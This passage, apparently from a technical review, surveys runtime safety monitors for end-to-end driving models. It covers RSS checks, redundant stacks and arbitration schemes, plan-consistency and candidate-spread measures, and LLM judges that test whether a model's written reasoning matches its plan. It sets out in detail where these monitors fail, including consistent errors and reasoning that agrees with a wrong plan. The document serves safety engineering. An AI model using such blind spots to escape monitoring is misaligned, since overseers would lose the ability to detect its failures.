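| Both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 39.1 m |

The proof that this gap is enough has two steps. First, because the rear car brakes less hard than the front car might, the distance between them is smallest either at the start or when both have stopped, so comparing their stopping distances covers the worst case. Second, a collision can't happen unless the gap first becomes too small, and at that moment the required braking can still prevent it. In Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, the car brakes from that moment until it has restored the gap or stopped.

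With the stopped van, RSS accepts both safe plans. Stack B is already slowing, and the gap it needs shrinks with its speed. Stack A has moved over while the van is still 22 metres away, and RSS treats a situation as dangerous only when the lengthwise and sideways distances are both too small. Both are too small for the plan that clips the van's corner, so the veto brakes at 17.8 metres, just in time. But RSS would also make a car brake if it started to pull out only 15 metres before the van, even if its path would have cleared the van.

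A regulator who wants fewer false vetoes can assume milder braking by the car in front, but the proof fails whenever that car brakes harder than assumed. Assuming unlimited braking covers every case, but the self-driving car would have to treat each vehicle ahead as stationary, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that traffic could not flow that way. The check takes little computation because it considers one road user at a time and applies the strictest resulting limit.

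RSS requires the positions of other road users. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) points out that RSS assumes perfect perception and a driving system that never malfunctions. With a plan-only driving model, the positions have to come from the second stack. Some safety controllers lack this second source. In *Enhance Planning with Physics-informed Safety Controller for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues optimise the car's motion around an obstacle map from the driving network itself. Like every check on decoded perception, their controller therefore can't account for objects that the network has missed.

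### Voting among three channels

With three channels, a majority can settle a yes-or-no question such as whether to brake hard for the car ahead. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, use the example of a camera, a radar and a lidar, each with its own detection system. Suppose each gives the wrong answer with a probability ε of 1 in 1,000, and their errors are independent. If any one channel can trigger the brakes, unnecessary braking becomes about three times as common as with a single channel, a factor also given in Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* (2025). If all three must agree, missed braking becomes about three times as common. If two out of three decide, the probability of each error falls to 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 3 in a million. Shared errors reduce this gain, as they did for two perception systems.

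Another advantage of this arrangement is that engineers can test it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of one fatality in a billion hours, and proving that a single system meets it would take about a billion hours of driving. If the channels decide by majority vote and their errors are independent, each needs an error rate of only about 1 in 55,000 hours. The researchers estimate that validating their own sensor design would take around 100,000 hours of data.

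A majority vote can fail when the stacks output plans instead of yes-or-no answers. If one stack passes a van on the left, another waits, and a third reverses to take a different road, no plan has a majority. Mobileye therefore replaces the vote with a scheme called primary, guardian and fallback. As Mobileye describes it, the primary and the fallback are self-driving systems that each output a trajectory, while the guardian only accepts or rejects the primary's trajectory. The car follows the primary's trajectory if the guardian accepts it and the fallback's if not.

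Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz state that this scheme has the same error property as a majority vote. The result is easy to check, because the system can go wrong in only three ways:

- the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it: ε · ε
- the primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too: ε · (1 − ε) · ε
- the primary is right, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong: (1 − ε) · ε · ε

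The sum is again 3ε² − 2ε³. If the primary plans to pass the van and the fallback plans to wait, the car passes, provided the guardian finds the primary's plan valid. The difference between the two plans never triggers an alarm. However, nothing checks the fallback's plan, so its quality matters whenever the guardian intervenes.

In Hanselaar and colleagues' Safety Shell, any of several complete stacks can take over from another. An arbiter tests every stack's plan against every stack's picture of the surroundings. Each stack has a preference score, which is higher for a stack that continues the journey than for one that stops. The stack in control also has a safety score, which falls as a predicted danger comes closer. Another stack can take over only if its own plan is safe and its preference score is at least as high as the current stack's safety score, so less preferred stacks become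 eligible only as the danger approaches. If no stack has a safe plan, the arbiter triggers an emergency manoeuvre close to the last moment at which one would still work.

This delay gives the driving model a chance to correct itself. In the scene with the pedestrian behind the parked van, the arbiter could wait about 1.1 seconds before braking. In simulations, Hanselaar and colleagues found the Safety Shell at least as safe as the alternatives, with fewer interruptions to automated driving. But the design assumes that every stack outputs its own description of the scene. If an end-to-end model outputs only a plan, the other stacks could check that plan, but the model could not help check theirs. If the second stack reported an object that was not there, the model would provide no evidence against it.

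### What suppliers and carmakers have published

NVIDIA says its DRIVE AV software, which is used in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, has an end-to-end stack that does the core driving alongside a "classical" safety stack that adds redundancy and guardrails. The CLA's system is Level 2, so a human must supervise it at all times.

The classical stack appears to have its own perception, since Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes redundancy across sensing, planning and execution. Kani does not specify whether the stacks share cameras, network designs or training labels. How the two divide control is also unclear. The term "guardrails" suggests a veto, as does the aim of keeping the car "within safe boundaries" in IT-Online's report on the new S-Class. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's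 chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of the system. Neither NVIDIA's launch post nor Kani's article explains what happens when the stacks disagree or gives the frequency with which one overrules the other.

Kani points out that Euro NCAP, the European crash-test body, named the CLA its best performer of 2025 among a record 49 models. Its tests cover automatic emergency braking, lane keeping and crash protection, but they score the whole car, so they do not show what the second stack contributed.

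Running two stacks in parallel matters more when no driver is supervising. Soares's *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* describes end-to-end and classical stacks running in parallel in a car intended for future robotaxi service at Level 4, where the system drives without supervision under set conditions. NVIDIA (2026) plans to launch robotaxis with Uber in Los Angeles and San Francisco in the first half of 2027. According to TradingPedia (2026), Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA extended their partnership on 16 October 2026 but gave no launch schedule and described Level 4 as a future aim.

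Volvo announced an expanded programme with NVIDIA a day earlier. Mannes reports in *Volvo Cars expands automated driving partnership with Nvidia* that Volvo's head of software engineering told Reuters the first features would need a supervising driver and should reach cars before 2030. Volvo will use NVIDIA's driving software and Halos safety system. According to EcoloAuto's *Volvo et NVIDIA visent la conduite automatisée de porte à porte*, it is also taking part in an NVIDIA evaluation framework that combines simulation, physical and road tests, and monitoring of cars in use. The framework is meant to produce measurable data on how the systems behave, which could eventually include how often the stacks disagree.

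Mobileye has explained its decision rule much more clearly. A guardian channel decides between the primary and the fallback. In the simplest example, the camera is the primary, the radar the guardian and the lidar the fallback. *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) shows that Mobileye was already developing two completely separate self-driving systems. But its case for the scheme rests on the theorem about independent errors, and neither the article on the scheme nor the slides by Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz include intervention rates from the road.

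An end-to-end model plays a much smaller role at Mobileye than at NVIDIA. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz mention an extra network head that outputs control commands directly, and call it acceptable as a redundant component with a short average time between failures. They argue that training on human driving favours common mistakes, such as rolling through a stop sign, over rare correct behaviour, such as making the full stop the law requires. Their slides class Waymo's robotaxi system as a compound one centred on lidar, but that is a competitor's description and not evidence of how Waymo's software settles disagreements.

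### What the second stack costs

Every additional stack needs its own computing power. According to NVIDIA's safety report, full autonomy needs up to 100 times as much as advanced cars in production. Volvo Cars' *From car to cloud* (2024) lists the EX90's capacity as over 250 trillion operations a second and describes plans for cars with up to 1,000 trillion later in the decade. Mobileye uses a much smaller chip, with a capacity of 34 trillion. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate that a standard network detecting objects in 32 images, ten times a second, would need about 100 trillion operations a second for its encoder alone. They report that a redesigned network runs 100 times faster, and stress that each subsystem must be very efficient because the car has to run several.

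Running the second stack less often might save computing power. Kaljavesi and colleagues suggest that a monitoring network could take as long as a human safety driver needs to react, typically about 1.2 seconds. But in the pedestrian scene, the car has to start braking within 1.1 seconds, so a network that took 1.2 seconds would respond too late even if it detected the pedestrian in its first image.

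Handing over control takes time too. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) measured the switch from a planner running outside the vehicle to one on board after an RSS violation. Starting the on-board planner from an inactive state took 96 milliseconds on average. Adding this delay to ρ increases the minimum gap in the example above by about 1.5 metres. A planner already running at a low update rate took over faster, but it uses computing power all the time.

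A second stack also brakes for objects that do not exist. According to Hanselaar and colleagues, comparing the two stacks' perception directly makes this worse because different systems constantly disagree about details that don't affect safety. One alternative they describe lets the main planner use only space that both systems consider free. A false object then makes the plan more cautious without triggering a switch. This is difficult to apply to an end-to-end model, which may have no input for a map of free space.

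The fallback may also drive worse than the model it overrules. A simple fallback stops in the lane, which Hanselaar and colleagues consider unsafe on a motorway or a railway crossing. Whether the exchange pays off depends on how often the monitor rejects good plans. Let *p* be the share of the model's plans that would fail, *m* the share of these that the monitor misses, *r* the share of good plans that it rejects, and *f* the fallback's failure rate. The combined failure rate is

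P(failure) = p·m + [p·(1 − m) + (1 − p)·r] · f

Suppose the model fails once in 1,000 decisions, the monitor misses 10% of those failures, and the fallback fails in 5% of the cases it takes over.

| Good plans that the monitor rejects | Failures of the combined system |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 5,100 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,550 |
| 1.7% | 1 in 1,000, the same as the model alone |
| 5% | 1 in 380 |

With these numbers, a monitor that catches nine failures out of ten makes the car less safe if it rejects more than 1.7% of good plans. RiskMonitor, as set up for its braking test, had a false alarm rate at least three times that high. The calculation assumes that the fallback fails equally often in easy and hard scenes and that all failures are equally serious. If the fallback rarely fails on quiet roads, more false alarms could be acceptable there. The break-even point falls as the driving model improves,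 because the monitor has fewer failures to prevent. If the model failed once in 10,000 decisions, the break-even point would be about 0.17%.

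## Comparing successive and alternative plans from the same model

A monitor can compare plans from the driving model itself, without an object list or access to the latent representation. This takes little extra computation because the model already replans several times a second, and some models compute many candidates at each step. A second driving stack would need its own perception, planner and computing power. Strong disagreement between the plans suggests that the model's planning is unstable in that scene. Agreement is weaker evidence that the plan is right, because a model can repeat the same mistake at every step.

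### From two successive plans to one score

Suppose that the car in the pedestrian scene replans every half second and that each plan has six waypoints, from 0.5 to 3 seconds ahead. The previous plan gives positions relative to where the car was half a second ago, so the monitor first moves it into the car's current frame:

p′ = R(−φ) · (p − d)

Here *p* is a waypoint of the previous plan, *d* the distance the car has since moved in each direction, φ the angle it has turned, and R(−φ) the rotation that undoes this turn. Both *d* and φ come from the car's motion sensors. An error of one degree in φ shifts a waypoint 27.5 metres ahead by about half a metre, so poor motion data can look like disagreement between the plans.

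The monitor then matches the times. The previous plan's waypoint for one second ahead refers to the same moment as the new plan's waypoint for half a second ahead, so five of the six waypoints have a partner. If the new waypoints are *q*₁ to *q*₆, the two usual scores are

mean displacement = (|q₁ − p′₂| + |q₂ − p′₃| + … + |q₅ − p′₆|) / 5

final displacement = |q₅ − p′₆|

When a model replans ten times a second but spaces its waypoints half a second apart, the waypoints of consecutive plans fall at different times, so a monitor needs to interpolate between waypoints or compare each plan with the one from half a second earlier.

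In the example, the previous plan has the car drive straight at 11 metres a second. The pedestrian then appears, and the new plan has the car brake at 6 metres per second squared. Positions are in metres straight ahead.

| Time from now | Previous plan, old frame | Previous plan, current frame | New plan | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5.5 | 0 | none | none |
| 0.5 s | 11.0 | 5.5 | 4.75 | 0.75 |
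| 1.0 s | 16.5 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 s | 22.0 | 16.5 | 9.75 | 6.75 |
| 2.0 s | 27.5 | 22.0 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| 2.5 s | 33.0 | 27.5 | 10.1 | 17.4 |
| 3.0 s | none | none | 10.1 | none |

The mean displacement is 8.0 metres and the final displacement 17.4 metres, although the new plan is correct. If the network fails to detect the pedestrian, the new plan continues at 11 metres a second and both displacements are zero.

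Single comparisons are noisy, so the last step is to filter them. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, made ten predictions a second, averaged each with those from the previous three seconds, and counted an average above 0.5 as a predicted failure. In a monitor that read the car's speed, steering and acceleration, the filter raised accuracy from 75.9% to 78.2% and made it much steadier. If the prediction jumps from 0 to 1, the average takes 1.6 seconds to pass 0.5, but the car has to start braking for the pedestrian within 1.1 seconds, so a filter this long only suits warnings that come several seconds ahead.

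### Predicting disengagements from a sequence of plans

In *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues trained a network to give early warning of disengagements, when a human has to take over from the automated system, by recognising the sequences of plans that precede them. They used more than 2,600 disengagements from over six months of test drives by BMW development vehicles.

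In the method Kuhn describes, each disengagement recording covers the ten seconds before the disengagement and contains 100 plans, each with 30 points for the next three seconds. An equal number of recordings came from undisturbed driving. The network received three seconds of plans at a time, rotated to a common heading so that it could not learn to associate failures with a road's compass direction.

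In one recording, seven seconds before the disengagement, the car planned to move into the left lane. It stayed on the right, and each new plan proposed a sharper turn to complete the lane change. The last plan brought the car to a halt, and the safety driver took over.

Kuhn compared the network with monitors that read other signals.

| What the monitor reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Length and curvature of a single plan | 0.719 |
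| Length and curvature of successive plans | 0.779 |
| The car's motion | 0.852 |
| Successive plans | 0.872 |
| Camera images | 0.915 |
| The car's motion and camera images | 0.953 |
| The car's motion, camera images and plans | 0.956 |

The plans did slightly better than the car's motion overall because they were more informative more than three seconds before a disengagement. In the last three seconds, the car's motion was slightly more informative because the trouble had begun to affect how the car drove. Adding the plans to the combination of motion and images brought almost no gain. Advani and colleagues likewise found that the plan, the car's motion and the driving command were strong predictors of VAD's planning errors, but they did not test how plans change over time.

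The network may partly have learned to recognise slow driving rather than disagreement between plans. Cars drove more slowly before disengagements, and the average bend from one segment of a plan to the next was above 45 degrees in the last four seconds before a disengagement, compared with about 25 degrees in undisturbed driving. No moving car turns that sharply every tenth of a second. The bends are probably so large because the waypoints of a slow or stationary car almost coincide, which makes the direction between them mostly noise.

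Half of the test recordings ended in a disengagement, far more than in real driving, so a much smaller share of the alarms would be correct on the road. The BMW system also predates UniAD and the other end-to-end models described here, so the figures may not apply to them.

### Measuring plan stability across a dataset

Researchers who build end-to-end models mostly treat unstable plans as a fault to fix in the model's design. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2025) introduced trajectory prediction consistency (TPC), which measures how far apart successive plans are over the period they share, after a change of frame like the one above. Lower values mean steadier plans. The paper also introduced MomAD, a model based on SparseDrive that finds the candidate plan closest to the previous plan and uses it, together with information from the previous step, to generate new candidates.

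MomAD finds the closest candidate using the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any waypoint on either plan to the nearest waypoint on the other. This worked slightly better than the ordinary point-by-point distance in closed-loop tests. However, it ignores timing, which is a drawback for a safety monitor. If one plan brakes early and another brakes late but both stop at the same place, it understates the difference.

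On nuScenes, averaged over horizons of one, two and three seconds, steadier plans did not always mean fewer collisions.

| Model | TPC | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.68 m | 0.61% |
| VAD | 0.64 m | 0.21% |
| SparseDrive | 0.57 m | 0.08% |
| MomAD | 0.54 m | 0.09% |

MomAD's gains over SparseDrive were clearer on 17 scenes with turns, where its TPC was 0.63 metres, compared with 0.79 for SparseDrive, and its collision rate was 0.32%, compared with 0.40%. In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, MomAD successfully completed 18.1% of the routes and SparseDrive completed 16.7%.

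Song and colleagues describe TPC as a statistic for a whole dataset, not for individual moments, and they did not test it as an alarm. Papers on newer models still report it. *MomWorld* (2026) follows the same protocol, and *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) reports TPC values of 1.04, 1.31 and 1.60 metres at four, five and six seconds, against 1.19, 1.45 and 1.61 for MomAD. These results do not show whether a jump between two plans predicts a crash.

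*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that less consistent plans mean less safe driving. It describes a planner trained on scored alternative trajectories as well as the human driver's path, and tested on NAVSIM v2, a version of the benchmark that also scores consistency between successive plans. On a set of difficult scenes, the expanded training raised the overall score from 50.8 to 56.1. In the simulated continuations of those scenes, the collision score improved by 4.7 points, but the consistency score fell from 70.6 to 32.3. A consistency monitor with a threshold tuned before the expanded training would probably have raised many more alarms after it, although the planner drove more safely in the test.

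A design like MomAD's favours continuity with the previous plan, so successive plans agree more often whether or not they are right. Engineers therefore have to reset the monitor's alarm threshold whenever the planner changes.

### When two manoeuvres are both reasonable

A single distance between plans also fails when the scene allows more than one safe manoeuvre, as with the van stopped in the car's lane. Suppose a model scores passing at 55% and waiting at 45%, and half a second later the scores are reversed. The scores have changed little, but the highest-scoring plan has switched from passing to waiting, so the distance between successive plans jumps to several metres.

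The remedy is to compare all the model's candidate plans at one step with all those at the next. This is easy for models that score a set of candidates. Others, such as Alpamayo, turn random noise into a trajectory, so a monitor can sample plans by running that stage repeatedly.

One measure for comparing two such samples is the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)]

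Here *x* and *x′* are plans drawn at the earlier step, *y* and *y′* are plans drawn at the later one, E is the average over many draws, and *k* is a similarity that is near 1 for similar plans and near 0 for very different ones. If *p* is the share of plans that pass the van at the earlier step and *q* the share at the later step, the formula reduces to

MMD² ≈ 2·(p − q)²

A move from 55% to 45% gives 0.02 and a move from 95% to 5% gives 1.62, although the distance between the top-rated plans is about the same in both cases.

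*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) applies this principle in a monitor called STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency). STAC was designed for robot controllers that sample a sequence of *h* actions, execute the first *k* and then sample again, so that two successive sequences overlap for *h* − *k* actions. It draws a batch of sequences at each step, computes a statistical distance such as MMD between successive batches over the overlap, and adds up the distances since the task began. It raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold set from successful runs.

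STAC was tested on robot manipulation, not on road vehicles. In the main simulated task, two mobile robot arms had to close a box, including boxes of unfamiliar sizes. The controller succeeded in 67% of runs.

| Monitor | Failed runs detected | Successful runs without an alarm | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC with MMD | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Smallest distance between successive samples | 100% | 77% | 85% |
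| Unfamiliar input, judged by the controller's own features | 94% | 70% | 78% |
| Variance among the samples at one step | 26% | 96% | 72% |

Two baselines based on the controller's own training error were nearly as accurate as STAC, at 94% and 95%. In a second simulated task, where successful runs could take quite different courses, STAC was the only method with a balanced accuracy above 90%. On a real robot that pushed a chair, it detected eight of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

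*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) mentions a more recent detector that scores inconsistent successive actions, but it too was developed for manipulation. Using STAC in a car would require solving at least two problems. First, a box-closing task lasts seconds and has a fixed end, but on an hour's drive the sum of distances would eventually exceed any threshold, so the monitor would need to count only a recent period. Second, if the model stays evenly split between passing and waiting, successive distributions match and STAC gives no alarm, even though a car that picks one plan at random each time could waver between lanes. The monitor should therefore track the plan the car follows as well as the distribution.

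### Spread among candidates and ensemble members

A monitor can also measure how much the plans at a single moment differ. Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur*, did this for Hydra-MDP, a planner that scores a fixed set of 8,192 trajectories. Taking the spread over the whole set would be misleading, because many neighbouring trajectories are nearly identical and receive nearly identical scores. Their measure, cluster entropy, takes 100 candidates and sorts them into five groups by direction: sharp left, slight left, forward, slight right and sharp right. The scores in each group are added up and converted to shares *p*₁ to *p*₅ that sum to 1:

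H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₅ ln p₅)

*H* is zero if one direction has the whole score and ln 5, or about 1.61, if all five are equal. Sima and colleagues set the alarm threshold at half the maximum, about 0.8. An even split between two directions, such as left and straight on, gives only ln 2, or 0.69, so it would not trigger an alarm. Plans are also grouped by direction and not by speed. In the pedestrian scene, plans that brake and plans that drive on would probably all count as "forward", and the entropy would stay low even if the planner scored them equally.

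The researchers tested whether the measure could identify when the planner's chosen plan would fail, which they defined as a NAVSIM score of zero.

| Measure | Failures detected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between the planner's separate scores | 41.3% | 68.3% |
| Entropy over all 100 candidates | 61.7% | 70.4% |
| Entropy after grouping by predicted scores | 62.5% | 72.2% |
| Cluster entropy | 62.8% | 73.6% |
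| Never raising an alarm | 0% | 84.4% |

Grouping by direction improved detection by only about one percentage point over no grouping. In the table, 15.6% of the moments were failures. At that rate, cluster entropy would flag 98 of the 156 failures in every 1,000 moments, along with 206 harmless moments, so about a third of its alarms would be correct.

Two other results in the paper do not fit these rates. The same planner averaged 90.3 out of 100 on the same benchmark, which is impossible if 15.6% of its plans scored zero. When an alarm replaced the plan with a cautious fallback, the progress score fell from 86.5 to 8.2, which can only happen if the fallback took over at far more than 30% of the moments. If real failures made up about 4% of the moments, which is more consistent with the published average, fewer than one alarm in ten would be correct at the same detection and false alarm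 rates.

Sima and colleagues mainly used the measure to change the planner while it drives. Centaur uses the last four frames to adjust the planner's weights slightly and reduce the entropy, which raised the average score from 90.3 to 92.6 in an open-loop test. A planner continually trained to look certain is poorly suited to uncertainty monitoring, so a builder who wants both adaptation and monitoring should compute the entropy before the adjustment.

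An ensemble instead measures spread by running several separately trained networks on the same input. Kuhn included one as a baseline for predicting disengagements. The variance among its five outputs had an AUROC of 0.635, compared with 0.846 for a small network that used only the car's motion. Seven seconds before a disengagement, the ensemble's predictions were no better than chance. It also took 81 milliseconds per prediction, while the small network took 4. Xiong and colleagues measured the spread of UniAD's plans with random units switched off, and that spread barely beat chance at predicting collisions. These results don't rule out a better ensemble, but they give little reason to run five copies of a driving model.

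### Steady mistakes and justified changes

All these measures can miss an error that the model makes consistently. Suppose the driving model never detects the pedestrian behind the van. Every half second it plans to continue at 11 metres a second, so the displacement between successive plans stays at zero. Sampling 100 plans gives 100 versions of driving straight on, so the cluster entropy is close to zero. Other networks trained on the same data may miss her too. In that case, the car hits her at about 2.1 seconds and none of the measures triggers an alarm.

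Agia and colleagues measured how much this matters for robots. They chose conditions in which the controller mostly failed steadily, for instance by stalling or drifting off course, and STAC detected only 44% of the failures. Adding a vision-language model that analyzed video of the robot raised this to 93%, but also added 7 percentage points to the false alarm rate. One such model took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable for a stalled robot arm but too slow to help the pedestrian. Sima and colleagues show a driving example in which the planner gave a bad plan such high confidence that adjusting the planner's weights did not change its choice.

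The opposite error, a false alarm, occurs when something really has changed. The correct braking plan in the worked example had a mean displacement of 8.0 metres, and Kuhn points out that objects that appear suddenly in ordinary driving also force the car to keep adjusting its plans. If the fallback is to brake, a false alarm does little harm while the model is already braking, but it is more dangerous during a justified swerve because hard braking uses grip that the tyres need for turning.

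The next plan helps to separate a justified change from erratic behaviour. If the model keeps detecting the pedestrian, its plan half a second later has the same stopping point and the displacement falls back to zero. If the model loses her again, the car has by then slowed to 8 metres a second, and a plan to continue at that speed lies on average 7.2 metres from the previous braking plan. A monitor could therefore ignore one large jump and raise an alarm if another follows within a second. In this scene the second jump comes after half a second, which still leaves time to brake. This rule would raise a false alarm if a pedestrian stepped into the road and straight back onto the kerb.

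## Checking the plan against the reasoning the model writes out

A vision-language-action model writes a sentence with each plan, such as "change lane left because the gap is clear". A monitor can test this sentence against the plan, in addition to comparing successive plans.

Using a model's written reasoning to monitor its plan takes two checks, because the reasoning may be false and the plan may not follow it. Comparing the reasoning with the plan reveals only whether the plan follows it. If the model writes "keep lane since the road ahead is clear" and drives into a pedestrian, the two agree, and only checking the reasoning against the scene could catch the error.

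### Is the sentence true of the scene?

Yu and colleagues studied both checks on Alpamayo 1.5, a successor to Alpamayo-R1. They ran it in a simulator that rebuilds real drives as 3D scenes, and collected 150 pairs of a text and a 6.4-second plan in a dataset called DriveAlignBench. They count a text as reliable if it meets three criteria:

- the camera images support every fact that the text uses to justify the manoeuvre;
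- the manoeuvre would be safe in the real scene;
- the facts plausibly justify the manoeuvre.

The annotators judged the texts without seeing the plans. They found 100 of the 150 reliable. Of the other 50, 43 relied on a claim the images did not support, 7 proposed an unsafe manoeuvre and 6 were incoherent (six texts failed two criteria). In one text, the model justified keeping its distance by citing a vehicle "directly ahead in our lane" that was actually in the next lane.

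| Decision in the text | Reliable texts |
|---|---|
| Keep the lane | 61 of 75 |
| Hold a set speed | 8 of 10 |
| Follow the vehicle ahead | 40 of 52 |
| Search for a gap | 6 of 13 |
| Change lane | 16 of 42 |
| Yield | 3 of 8 |
| Accelerate to overtake | 3 of 10 |

The reasoning texts were mostly sound for routine driving but mostly unsound for lane changes, overtaking and yielding. Yu and colleagues picked scenes for variety, so the overall figure of one third is not an estimate for ordinary traffic. The reliability labels are also partly subjective. On a separate set of hazardous scenes, two annotators agreed on only 13 of 19 texts.

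*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured omissions in models' written reasoning in the CARLA simulator. With a pedestrian in the car's lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, 76% of Alpamayo 1.5's texts mentioned the person, compared with 25% for ORION, another vision-language-action model. Alpamayo learned from real images, so it may do better on real roads.

Yu and colleagues used human labels to separate reliable reasoning texts from unreliable ones, but such labels aren't available while a car is driving. They did not test their monitors on the unreliable texts, which accompanied 8 of the 17 unsafe plans among the 150. A builder could compare the text with the object list from a separate perception system and raise an alarm when the text omits a listed pedestrian who is in the car's path.

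Another option is to train a critic. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, trained a small vision-language model to judge, among other things, whether a scene description matches the camera image. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on matching and on mismatched descriptions, was 81%, measured against labels from Google's Gemini model. If it were 81% accurate on both kinds and a third of all descriptions were wrong, about one in ten of the descriptions it accepted would still be wrong. They used the critic for training, not as a filter while driving.

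### Does the plan carry out the sentence?

In 26 of the 100 pairs with reliable texts, the annotators found that the plan contradicted, omitted or departed substantially from the stated manoeuvre. Yu and colleagues built three monitors to detect these cases automatically.

The rule-based monitor converts the text and the plan into labels from one fixed list of manoeuvres. It uses a dictionary of 200 phrases for the text, and thresholds on speed, acceleration and curvature for the plan. It raises an alarm unless every manoeuvre in the text also appears in the plan, in the same order.

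The ego-frame monitor replaces the dictionary with a judge, usually a large language model, that reads the text and the plan and rates their consistency from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 or 2 triggers an alarm. The judge receives one waypoint for every 0.8 seconds, with position, speed and acceleration, all relative to the car's initial heading.

The lane-aware monitor gives the judge the same data and adds the plan's position relative to a lane on a detailed map. It retrieves the routes that lead on from the car's position and picks the one closest to the plan:

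route = the candidate *j* with the smallest Σ (eₖⱼ)²

Here eₖⱼ is the sideways distance from waypoint *k* to the centre of candidate lane *j*, and the sum is over the whole plan. This gives the judge a measure of how far the car moves from the lane's centre over time.

Lane geometry helps because a bend looks like a sideways manoeuvre when the only reference is the car's initial heading. At 11 metres a second, a car covers about 70 metres in 6.4 seconds. On a gentle bend with a radius of 375 metres, it ends up about 6.6 metres to the side, nearly two lane widths, even if it never leaves its lane. In one pair, Alpamayo wrote that it would nudge left around a trash bin, but its plan ended 6.58 metres to the right of the initial heading, so the ego-frame monitor raised a false alarm. The lane bent right, and relative to its centre the plan moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, which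 matched the written reasoning.

Yu and colleagues ran each judge-based monitor with four judges. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high.

| Monitor | Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | none | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Ego-frame | Qwen3.5-4B | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Ego-frame | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
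| Ego-frame | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Ego-frame | Jev 1.14 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Lane-aware | Qwen3.5-4B | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Lane-aware | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Lane-aware | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Lane-aware | Jev 1.14 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

Adding lane data raised F1 from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, mainly by reducing false alarms, which fell from 15 to 4 with Claude Opus 5.5 as judge. The small Qwen model with lane data outperformed the much larger Opus model without it. Yu and colleagues also adapted the scoring instructions and examples to the new data, so the gain reflects both changes.

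The method is weak where the road forks. The monitor picks the route that fits the plan, so if the plan wrongly takes an exit, it would still lie close to the centre of the exit lane. The judge would have to detect the error from the change of heading, which it also receives.

Some errors remained even with lane data. Qwen rejected a text about stopping because the car was still creeping forward at a few centimetres a second. Judges also misread texts about keeping a distance, since they were given the car's motion but not the gap to the vehicle ahead. In one case, mild acceleration looked like a closing gap, although the annotators considered the plan consistent and safe.

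These errors show that the check reintroduces much of a perception interface. Testing "change lane left" requires a map and the car's exact position on it. Testing "keep distance" or "yield" would require the positions and speeds of other road users, which is most of an object list. The check therefore needs the least outside data for simple statements about speed. In the van scene, a plan that holds 11 metres a second contradicts a text about slowing down, regardless of the lane.

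### Unsafe plans, false alarms and delay

An inconsistent plan is not always unsafe. Annotators marked 9 of the 100 plans as unsafe. Seven of these were inconsistent with their texts, as were 19 of the 91 safe plans. The lane-aware monitor flagged all seven unsafe inconsistent plans with every judge. The two other unsafe plans matched their texts, so even a perfect consistency monitor would miss them.

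| Monitor | Unsafe plans flagged, of 9 | Safe plans flagged, of 91 | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | not measured |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| Lane-aware, Qwen3.5-4B | 7 | 32 | 30.5 s |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 7 | 38 | 0.10 s |
| Rule-based | 2 | 20 | 0.002 s |
| Alarm if a road user is within two seconds' reach | 4 | 33 | not measured |
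| Alarm on unusual camera images (better of two versions) | 3 | 16 | not measured |

There were only nine unsafe plans, so catching seven of them is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 40% to 97%. The evidence on false alarms is clearer. Even the best configuration flagged one safe plan in five, and 18 of its 25 alarms were for safe plans. The last two rows are simple baselines that ignore the text. Yu and colleagues could not compare their monitors with a stronger one such as Argus, because the simulator doesn't expose all the data such a monitor needs.

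They also searched 117 hazardous or unusual scenes and found 15 unsafe plans with reliable texts. Ten of these plans were inconsistent with their texts. Depending on the judge, the lane-aware monitor flagged 7 to 10 of the 15 and the ego-frame monitor flagged 7 to 9, so lane data made no clear difference.

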